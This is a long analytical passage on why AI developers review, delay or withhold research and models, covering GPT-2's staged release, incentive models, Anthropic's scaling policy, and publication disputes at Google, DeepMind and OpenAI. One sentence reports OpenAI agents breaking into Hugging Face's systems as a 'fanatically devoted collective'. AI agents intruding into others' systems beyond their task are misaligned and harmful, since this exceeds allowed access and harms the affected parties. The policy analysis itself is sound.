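Many researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. It had briefed journalists in advance, and some scientists complained that reporters could try the model before scientists could. OpenAI was also turning from a non-profit into a business and raising money. Others thought the technical advance was too modest for such alarm. One researcher made fun of the idea that a 0.8-point improvement on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text made the model dangerous.

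The argument for release did not depend on that suspicion. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that withholding the model was more dangerous than releasing it, because researchers needed to study it to prepare defences. His team had found that a text generator could be adapted to detect fake news. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) also made a case for release, though its author was undecided about what OpenAI should have done.

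On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models. The model's quality also surprised a former OpenAI intern. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he recalled searching the output of a system he worked on in 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and said he was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's unicorn story.

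Shevlane offers a reason why the two sides could not settle the matter. A warning that a model's new ability makes it dangerous is also a boast that its makers have achieved something new.

His interviews give some idea of what OpenAI's staff were thinking. Cameron remembered people urging the company not to release GPT-2 before the American midterm elections of November 2018. He also remembered sitting in an airport around the turn of the year, generating fake news about Theresa May and being alarmed at how good it was. He said the decision was partly about misuse and partly "a symbolic thing", meant to get AI researchers used to holding back risky work before it became very important to do so. OpenAI had also noticed that Google was working on similar models, and wanted to speak first so that it could "frame" the subject.

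So the critics were right that OpenAI wanted attention. But a company trying to change how a whole field publishes needs an audience, and attention is consistent with either motive. The attempt at changing norms had at least one success. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, believed he had copied the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. A safety researcher at another institute told him that the model itself would do little harm, but that a norm of caution would matter later, when laboratories might otherwise rush out far more powerful systems before making them safe. Leahy changed his mind. (His copy turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.)

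Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. He sent many invitations in bulk, most went unanswered, and he suspects that those who replied were unusually interested in AI risk. He also lacked free access to OpenAI's internal decisions. He discloses that he joined DeepMind in April 2022, after drafting the thesis. Cameron's account is still fairly persuasive, because someone who only wanted to make OpenAI look good probably wouldn't have volunteered that it was trying to get in ahead of Google.

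Other companies followed OpenAI's lead for mixed reasons. Hugging Face and AI21 withheld their larger models until OpenAI released its own, though AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. NVIDIA published the code for an even larger model but not the model itself. Cameron attributed this to fear of bad publicity, because he believed OpenAI had publicized the risks so heavily that it had "changed the press dynamics". If he is right, a practice that began at least partly as a precaution spread to some competitors because they wanted to protect their image.

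Concern about the press did not stop Google's cloud computing division from giving free computing time to both Leahy and the Brown students. One of the students told Shevlane that the division was happy to help but wanted them to release their model quietly, to avoid stories about Google handing out computing power for dangerous projects.

### How much rests on words

Much of the case rests on stated reasons, including OpenAI's charter, the opening passages of the safety frameworks and what staff told an interviewer afterwards. These are weak evidence by themselves, because a company that cared only about its image would give the same reasons. The charter deserves some weight, however, because it was awkward to publish at the time.

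When Salesforce released its model in September 2019, for example, it said it had sought advice from the Partnership on AI, which drew on values "from across society". A Partnership employee told Shevlane that the staff had supplied a list of questions but made no recommendation either way, and that nobody had consulted the partner organisations. Salesforce answered the questions itself and kept the answers confidential.

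OpenAI did change its behavior with GPT-2. It held the full model back for nine months, negotiated with outside researchers and assigned staff to look for misuse. But it had no product whose sales would suffer, it knew that others could reproduce the work, and it got a great deal of press coverage. It therefore gave up little by waiting, certainly compared with pausing a training run or withholding a commercial model, as companies did in 2026.

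OpenAI's handling of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, is harder to explain as publicity. Cameron says the company delayed the paper by some months, partly because of worries about AGI, and risked letting a competitor publish first. OpenAI released the paper in May 2020 without a blog post, and he says the staff deliberately made the paper long and dull. A delay that nobody outside the company knew about could not have improved its image. The lack of a blog post is on record, but Cameron is the only source for the length of the delay and the reasons for it.

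A month later OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 over the internet, and by July the model was famous. Customers never received a copy of the model, so the company could watch how they used it and cut off anyone who broke its rules. It could also charge them, and the arrangement doesn't show whether oversight or revenue mattered more to OpenAI.

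## Where the two motives agree, where they part, and what competition does to both

People who hold the third view of internal review think that cases like GPT-3, in which one arrangement served both oversight and revenue, are typical. They argue that most AI developers want both to prevent harm and to protect themselves, and that the two motives usually lead to the same precautions. A company's actions then depend less on its executives' sincerity than on their incentives. A sincere company with impatient investors may take fewer precautions than a cynical one whose customers insist on them.

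Supporters of this view disagree about what the incentives encourage. Some think safety is good for business. Others think firms adopt voluntary rules to avoid stricter laws, which can lead to either real or weak precautions. The most pessimistic expect competition to override either motive as soon as acting on it becomes expensive.

### The business case for safety

Even a company that cared nothing for other people would have reasons to do safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) list three: a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers, the research helps a company comply with regulations, and some of it makes the product more useful. Their example of the last is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers first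 developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful.

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left company values out of their analysis. They accept that reducing large-scale risks was an important motivation for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. But they were unsure how such values would affect a company's choice between lines of safety research, and they thought companies might become more profit-driven as the financial stakes grew.

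They sorted 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on improving human feedback and 24% on interpretability, which means working out how a model reasons from its internal values. None was specifically on multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, and they did not expect companies' incentive to work on it to grow much. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described those agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed individual members for the group's success. The count fits the idea that research follows incentives, and that some dangers get little research until there is an accident. But it stops in 2024 and omits unpublished work, so it doesn't show that companies had ignored the danger.

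Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he tries to create better incentives for his competitors. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If he is right, a competitor's managers could adopt a good precaution purely to attract job candidates. But he has an interest in telling this story, and he refers to the practice only as "X", so readers can't check whether competitors adopted it.

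Amodei also admits that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The business case for safety therefore also gives companies a reason to move faster.

A company can also lose customers by taking a precaution. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the court cases ended, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases.

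An executive who wanted only to stay on good terms with the government would have given in. But the refusal may have impressed staff and other customers, so it isn't clear evidence of a safety motive. A company has a different reputation with each group it depends on, and a decision that improves one can damage another.

### Heading off stricter laws

Economists began to study voluntary restraint seriously when American companies started to cut pollution without a legal order. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon called the change "strange, if not downright suspicious". One innocent explanation was that pollution is a sign of waste, so a factory that pollutes less also saves money. Lyon had already worked on a more political one.

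*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats politics as a market that consumers can enter at a cost, by organising and campaigning for a strict law. In ordinary markets, an established company may keep a competitor out by making entry unprofitable, for instance by building spare capacity. Companies can keep consumers out of politics by making them well enough off that a strict law no longer seems worth campaigning for.

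Suppose a strict law would be worth 12 to consumers and a successful campaign for it would cost them 5. They would campaign, for a net gain of 7. But if the companies voluntarily make changes worth 8, the law would add only 4, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so consumers don't campaign. They end up with 8 instead of 7, and the companies avoid the strictest part of the law. Both sides are better off than they would have been after a political fight, even though the companies acted entirely out of self-interest. Consumers would still have preferred to get the law without paying for a campaign.

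Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut releases when the threat grew. An AI developer with the same motive would strengthen its reviews when a law looked likely and relax them when the threat receded. Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, when there was little political interest in strict AI regulation. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that the weak prospects for regulation were already well known by then and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws.

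Voluntary programmes can also change what people ask of the government. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a study in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments in which fairly modest environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much tougher rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. If people respond similarly to AI, a joint promise like the one sixteen companies made in Seoul would relieve more political pressure than a single company's ethics committee, and could do so even if it were much weaker than the law it displaced.

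The bargain is worse for the public if companies can influence the law as well as avoid it. De Bettignies and Robinson show that companies may find it profitable to lobby for inefficient rules and then benefit from behaving like good citizens under them. In the example above, companies might first lobby until the best law consumers could hope for was worth only 6. A voluntary offer of 2 would then be enough to prevent a campaign, and it would make the companies look generous.

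Karnofsky hoped for nearly the opposite. In 2023 he worked with METR on the idea of frontier safety frameworks. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to try out practices that a law could later require. He says policymakers care a great deal about whether a precaution is feasible without slowing the industry much, so a law that requires what companies already do is easier to pass.

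Events have partly supported Karnofsky's view. California and New York now require developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. But legislators have largely let the companies decide what the frameworks contain, which a critic would also expect if companies were using them to head off stricter laws. Karnofsky himself says no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious precautions or a pause.

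A better sign of motive is whether a company supports laws that would make it do more than it already does. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require testing and limit how fast AI may improve itself. This looks like more than an attempt to keep the government away, though such rules could still benefit a leading company. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, that is no reason to let the industry police itself.

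### Competition as a limit on both motives

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that a developer depends on investors and suppliers of computing power for the billions of dollars each training run requires, and that these backers won't tolerate a safety policy that cuts into their returns. A company that began with a safety motive must therefore act much like any other profit-seeking company or lose the resources it needs to stay at the frontier. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, thinks what happened at Anthropic bears this out.

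Anthropic (2026) describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. Many people had understood earlier versions to contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if it crossed a danger threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped that idea. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

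Anthropic gave a safety reason for dropping a safety commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the company's main argument, which is that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic slowed down while others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

Karnofsky also describes how the old policy affected people inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next danger thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without a pause, perhaps of years, or something with a similar effect, so declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have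 been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track.

He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, competition can distort a review without anyone overruling the reviewers, by influencing what they conclude about the danger long before the chief executive has to decide whether to stop. An outsider reading the records would see only that the company had followed its own rules.

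Karnofsky had pushed for the new policy for a year, so he had reason to stress the faults of the old one. Still, an employee gains little by saying that his company had strong reasons to underestimate its own models. He also considers a company that made such a promise only to look good. He expects that the promise would have little effect and that the company would drop it when it became a burden, so in his account neither a sincere company nor an insincere one keeps the promise.

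Hermle and Leicht were wrong about how easy the change would be. Karnofsky began to push for it in February 2025 and describes the process as "very long and effortful". Parts of the old policy also worked despite competition. Karnofsky believes it made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) for help with chemical or biological weapons. This took work from many departments with other priorities, which cooperated because the company had set a public goal. But such goals may also have drawn attention away from less glamorous work. Karnofsky worries that the effort to protect models from theft led the company to underinvest in ordinary security.

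As part of the design, Karnofsky hoped that once a company had publicly associated a standard with safe development, it would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. He was using the reputation motive to serve a safety aim, which fits the mixed view. Shame apparently got the protections against jailbreaking built, but it was not enough to keep a commitment that might have halted the business for years.

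It's also debatable how little choice a leading developer has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and he considers the company profitable. It could presumably survive some months of lost sales, though it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI. On that reading, the company fears losing its lead more than going bankrupt, so it does have a choice, though an expensive one.

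If competition is the problem, the natural remedy is for competitors to slow down together, as Amodei proposed in September 2026. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, a step it could take alone, but said that common limits on the pace of progress would need the rest of the industry and some help from the government. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called such agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing the industry to accelerate.

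### A simple model of the decision

A little arithmetic makes it easier to see when the two motives agree. Suppose a company is considering a research project that would be worth B to it. The project has a probability p of causing harm, and the harm to other people would be H. If the harm happens, outsiders trace it to the company with probability q, and the company then suffers a loss R, from bad publicity, lost customers and so on. The company also gives some weight, w, to harm that befalls other people. It stops the project if

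p(qR + wH) > B

The left side is the expected loss from going ahead, as the company sees it. The term qR is the loss the company can expect to suffer if the harm occurs, and wH is the harm to others multiplied by w, which measures how much the company cares about that harm. If w is 0, it doesn't care at all, and if w is 1, it takes a loss to strangers as seriously as its own.

Two hypothetical companies at opposite extremes show how the motives differ. A reputation-led company sets w at 0 and stops a project if pqR is greater than B. A safety-led company ignores its own losses, counts harm to others in full, and stops a project if pH is greater than B. The table shows what both would do with three projects, each worth 10 to the company. The figures are invented and can be read as millions of dollars.

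| Project | p | q | R | H | Expected loss to the company (pqR) | Expected harm to others (pH) | Who stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing paper | 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 1 | Reputation-led company only |
| Dangerous result that is hard to trace | 0.02 | 0.05 | 200 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 100 | Safety-led company only |
| Visible disaster | 0.1 | 0.9 | 500 | 1,000 | 45 | 100 | Both |

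The embarrassing paper might report that the company's own chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names. Publishing it would have an even chance of causing a public row, and everyone would know whose chatbot it was, but it would harm almost nobody. It might help the people affected, in which case H would be negative and the safety-led company would have an extra reason to publish.

The dangerous result might be a method, described in a dull technical paper, that would help someone design a toxin. The chance that anyone will use it this way is small, and if somebody did, investigators would probably never connect the attack with the paper. A reputation-led company therefore expects to lose only 0.2 and publishes, although the expected harm to others is ten times what the project is worth.

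In the last case, a company is about to release an agent that could shut down hospital computers while carrying out a routine task. The harm is fairly likely, and everyone would know whose agent caused it. A company with either motive would hold the agent back, so the decision wouldn't show which motive the company had. If most serious dangers are like this one, the mixed view is right that sincerity hardly matters.

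Difficulty in tracing the harm only partly explains why the two companies treat the dangerous result differently. Even if investigators were certain to trace the attack, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 200, or 4, and the reputation-led company would still publish. Its loss is too small compared with the harm. A company can't lose much more than its total value, however much harm it does to other people. Similarly, according to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophe caused by AI.

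Real companies care about harm to themselves and harm to others, so the full formula fits them better. With w at 1, the totals for the three projects are 21, 100.2 and 145, and the company stops all of them. A company that suppresses an embarrassing paper may therefore also care a great deal about safety. For the dangerous result, the total is 0.2 + 100w, which exceeds 10 once w rises above 0.098. A company would therefore hold this paper back even if it valued harm to strangers at only about a tenth of harm to itself.

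### When a rival would cause the harm anyway

Suppose a competitor is working on the same dangerous result, and there is a 95% chance it would cause the same harm if the first company stopped. Stopping then averts only 5% of the expected harm of 100, or 5, which is less than the 10 the project is worth. The safety-led company therefore publishes a result it would have suppressed if it had no competitor. The reputation-led company was going to publish anyway, so an outsider could no longer tell the two companies apart.

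Competition can also change B. A company with no rivals that delays a product for a year can still sell it afterwards, so it might lose only 2 by waiting. If a competitor would take its customers in the meantime, it might lose the full 10. By Anthropic's argument about less responsible companies, stopping may avert no harm, or even add to it, if someone more reckless takes the lead as a result.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. The safety-led company proceeds only if the rival's probability is above 90%. At 85%, stopping would avert 15, so the company should hold the paper back. Karnofsky says it is very hard for a company to know the state of its competitors' safeguards, or even, to some extent, what their models can do. A company that wants to continue can easily settle on 95%. It can also easily decide that it is the responsible one,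 and its competitors may think the same of themselves.

The argument also doesn't work for every kind of harm. It works for the toxin method because a second publication adds little once the first is out. But with an agent that might shut down hospitals, a rival's agent would add to the danger from the company's own rather than replace it. Withholding the company's agent therefore still averts the full 100, whatever the rival does. The argument is stronger for a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as people permanently losing control of AI, than for accidents that can happen repeatedly.

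Some people would also reject the way the model counts, because on many ordinary views of morality a person should not help a poisoner merely because somebody else is likely to do so. Karnofsky allows that a company might one day have good reasons to pause by itself, including reasons unrelated to consequences, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to this in advance.

Stopping might influence the rival too. If it halved the rival's probability of causing the harm, from 95% to 47.5%, stopping would avert 52.5% of the expected harm, giving the safety-led company ample reason to stop. OpenAI hoped for this kind of influence when it withheld GPT-2 partly to get researchers used to caution. Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic in 2026 would have worked this way. He expected it to make the company look deluded and energise other developers, and thought it might help them raise money and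 recruit staff.

This disagreement depends on what the competitors want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that both stop, so an agreement that each side could verify would solve the problem. Karnofsky thinks AI is not like this at present, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. If he is right, only a rule that binds everyone would restore the full value of stopping. Developers have also tried to deal with the problem in their own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), for example, includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

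### Five tests of motive

Under this model, one test of a company's motives is what its reviewers block. The two motives lead to opposite decisions about work that is embarrassing but harmless, and about work that is dangerous but unlikely to attract attention. A reviewer who removes criticism of the company's products but lets a dangerous method through is protecting the company. Letting the method through is the stronger evidence, since a company with both motives would also want to remove the criticism.

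Another test is whether the review covers harms that are hard to trace, such as those that develop slowly, those that many companies cause together, and those that happen only if a criminal acts years later. A company with w at 0 would waste money by looking for them. A company may cover them because a law or an important customer requires it to, so the test is most useful when neither does.

It also matters who can overrule the reviewers, because the final decision depends on how much weight those people give to harm, even though the reviewers may give it a great deal. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps govern the company, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Such an override is stronger evidence about a review's power than about the company's motive. Founders who truly fear a catastrophe might keep one because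 they trust their own judgement more than a committee's.

The most informative test is how much money, time or competitive lead a company gives up when it delays, limits or drops work. Stopping a project shows that the company expects the harm from going ahead to outweigh the project's value to it, which tells an outsider almost nothing if the project was nearly worthless. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. To judge such a claim, an outsider would need to know roughly how much the company gave up and whether it would have lost the money anyway. Mowshowitz thinks that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because investors were the audience.

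The last test is whether a company's restraint survives when rivals move ahead. It is better at showing how strong a motive is than which motive it is. As competitors advance, a company that keeps waiting loses more and may prevent less harm, so safety gives it less reason to hold back than before. Concern for reputation may also weaken, because a company attracts less criticism for doing what everyone else is doing. If the company stops waiting, either motive could have been behind its original decision. If it keeps waiting despite heavy losses, its motive must have been strong, and the other four tests may help to show what that motive was.

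### The limits of inferring motive from conduct

All of these tests assume that an outsider knows roughly how dangerous a project was. To infer motive, the outsider would need to know how dangerous the executives believed it was, and they may have been wrong or had very little idea. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections for a model because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When a company's own estimate of p could reasonably fall anywhere in such a wide range, nobody can infer from its decision how much it cares about other people, since a company that releases a harmful model may have cared a lot but underestimated the risk.

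The formula also treats a company as though one person made every decision. But a safety researcher may write the assessment, a lawyer may edit it and an executive may act on it, each for different reasons. The company may then have no single motive. Google's external council may have been an example of this.

Costly restraint is also imperfect evidence of a company's motives. People find a sacrifice convincing because it is expensive, so a patient company that cared only about its image might make one to win their trust. It could give up 10 today, publicize it, and gain trust worth 15 over the next few years. A secret sacrifice, like the delay to the GPT-3 paper, doesn't raise this suspicion, but outsiders seldom hear of one except from people who worked at the company.

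## How firms review research papers before publication

Research papers are useful for testing a company's motives because outsiders can compare a leaked draft with the published version and see what the review changed. Outsiders can rarely do this when a company alters a product.

### Four reasons to hold back a paper

Suppose the savings coach team has written a paper on which arguments persuade people to save. Reviewers might delay it because it shows the chatbot pestering customers who are already in debt, which could embarrass the firm. They might also delay it because a competitor could copy the training method, because swindlers could misuse the findings, or because the study had too few volunteers to support its conclusions.

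Reviewers ask for different changes depending on their reason for reviewing. Those who fear embarrassment ask the authors to soften the tone or leave out the product's name. Those protecting a trade secret may only need to delay the paper, since a method loses commercial value as rivals catch up. Those who fear misuse ask the authors to remove the dangerous details or wait until someone has fixed the weakness. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI described a system that had found 948 flaws in Linux, each of which could give a user more control over a computer than they should have. The system also generated patches, and publishing the details of such flaws before people installed the patches would help attackers. Reviewers who care about quality ask for better evidence, whether or not the paper flatters the company.

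Firms may review papers to avoid embarrassment, which fits the reputation motive, or to prevent misuse, which fits the safety motive. They may also do it to keep commercial secrets, which fits neither motive because the aim is to protect income. Reviewers may have several reasons at once, and a company that has to explain itself will tend to give the most respectable one.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

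In 2020, Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its existing checks of scientists' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) revealed the new procedure, using internal communications and interviews with researchers. Staff had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. According to an internal web page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

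A longer version of the story, Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), lists more of the subjects, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, Israel, religion, location data, telecoms, and systems that recommend content. A safety motive could explain some of the choices. Software that sorts people by political affiliation could help a repressive government, and location data could help a stalker. The oil industry and telecoms look more like subjects on which Google might offend a customer or a regulator.

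The reporters described changes to three papers.

| Subject of the paper | Draft | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, and mentioned YouTube | Described how such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, without naming Google products |
| Understanding a foreign language | Referred to mistakes by Google Translate | Mentioned Google Translate in one sentence and the correction of inaccurate translations in another |
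| Language models that repeat their training data | Explained how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | Reported that models repeat personal data and copyrighted text, but left out the legal risks |

A senior manager's instructions for the first paper were to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though the manager added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". The review of the third paper involved more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers. Four staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if the company blocked sound work for reasons unrelated to quality.

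This is unusually good evidence that an internal review had an effect, because the drafts show what would have been published without it. But the effect was that readers learned less about possible harms. As for the tests of motive, the reviewers removed criticism of the company's products, and none of the reported changes removed anything that would have helped a criminal.

Google declined to comment on the story, so its reasons for these changes are not on record. Some of the changes could have been innocent. A company lawyer might reasonably cut opinions on copyright written by computer scientists without legal training, especially if someone suing Google could quote them. The reviewers left in that paper's central finding, that a model had reproduced a page of a Harry Potter novel, even though it was embarrassing. Google also published a lot of work on the harms of AI. Jeff Dean, who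 oversaw its research, counted more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year.

What happened to the paper on recommendation systems is harder to explain innocently. A reviewer who thought the concerns in it lacked support could have asked for evidence, but would also have wanted evidence for the benefits.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru's job at Google had ended three weeks before the story appeared. She had led its 12-person AI ethics team with Mitchell, and had worked on a paper arguing that AI that mimics human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. *Why companies are thinking twice about using artificial intelligence* (Vanian, 2021) reports that the paper also covered the electricity used to train such models. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish. Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought its date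 forward.

Dean objected that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them. This complaint about quality may have been fair, since a survey of a problem is incomplete if it omits known remedies. But a reviewer can usually deal with an omission by asking the authors to add what is missing. Google also seems to have been less concerned about balance when a paper leaned the other way, judging by the published version of the recommendation systems paper, though different people may have reviewed the two.

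Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through the sensitive topics review, so the episode is evidence of how Google treated an unwelcome paper and its author, but not of how that review worked. Google said it would review the circumstances of her departure, and Dean said the company was working to improve how it reviewed papers.

The departure brought Google the bad publicity it may have wanted to avoid. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, a non-profit concerned with bias in AI, told Vanian that it had "captured everyone's attention". Some people feared the departure would discourage research that conflicts with an employer's business interests.

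### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists at the company, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals.

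Commercial secrecy explains most of this delay. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design on which OpenAI later built its GPT models. Mora writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that Google has since delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI so that rivals could not profit from them. A six-month delay gives a firm a useful head start in a fast-moving business, but it makes less sense as a precaution against misuse unless somebody spends those months building a defence.

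The scientists said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The reason was probably more to avoid embarrassment than to keep secrets from rivals, who may learn little from an unfavourable comparison about how to build a better model. Yet DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which would have embarrassed a competitor. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid a feud, or worried that people would exploit the weaknesses.

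DeepMind responded that it still shared hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. It also argued that telling researchers early what they could publish would save them wasted effort, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*. VT News' *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls* notes that the company has a responsible disclosure policy for security findings. Such policies generally give the owner of a flawed system time to fix it before researchers publish, so delaying a paper on OpenAI's weaknesses could be a real precaution.

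The embargo can also be defended simply on the grounds that a company that pays for research doesn't owe its competitors the results. Iris.ai's chief executive warned that the rules would slow innovation, but that is a different complaint from accusing DeepMind of hiding a danger.

DeepMind expected to gain from the embargo, so holding back papers was not a sacrifice. Competition gives a company more reason to keep a valuable method secret, though it makes holding back a dangerous product harder. A developer that publishes less may therefore be no more cautious than before. Even secrecy meant for commercial gain can prevent harm if it keeps a powerful technique from a more reckless developer for six months. The motive for OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is also hard to judge, because OpenAI cited the risk of misuse but the delay could also have helped it commercially.

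DeepMind's output had already fallen before the *Financial Times* story. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found a particularly steep drop in DeepMind's publications on generative AI between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that the company may have deliberately published less, but also that it had changed from a pure research laboratory into the home of Gemini, Google's main AI product. Their data also show notable declines at Microsoft and three of the six universities they studied. DeepMind's rules cannot explain those declines, so something else probably contributed, such as a delay before papers reached the database.

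Staff can also stop writing papers even when no reviewer has refused one. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* that, according to the *Financial Times*, Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within a year.

### The departures from OpenAI's economic research team

OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects work. In December 2025, *WIRED* reported, citing four sources, that the company had become more "guarded" about publishing research suggesting that AI could be bad for the economy. The sources said at least two members of the team had left partly for this reason (Landymore, *Closed Book*).

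One of them was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". He then joined the testing non-profit METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

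According to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued in a memo to staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects".

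Fear of misuse is very unlikely to explain any delay, because an estimate of job losses doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Commercial secrecy might have played a small part, since data on how customers use ChatGPT would interest competitors. Concern about the quality of the research is a more plausible reason, because employment forecasts are uncertain and a false alarm from a leading developer could frighten a lot of people. But if that were the reason, OpenAI should have been just as careful with encouraging forecasts, and the sources complained specifically about its treatment of negative ones.

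Kwon's memo can also be read charitably, since a company that may put people out of work arguably ought to help them as well as count them. A critic would answer that talking about solutions is a convenient way to avoid saying how large the problem is. The case against Kwon's company is weaker than the one against Google because it relies on accounts from former staff and unnamed sources rather than on a comparison of drafts with published papers.

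OpenAI continued to publish on the subject. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether AI is likely to automate them, reorganise them, expand them or leave them much as they are. It identifies jobs at risk, but also stresses that early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern". *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), published in September, examines the tasks people take on outside their usual occupations. *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelancing site Upwork published in November, found shifting demand for freelancers, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

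OpenAI filed the first two under "Global Affairs" on its website and the third under "Company". This slightly supports Cunningham's complaint about advocacy, but the analysis may still have been sound.

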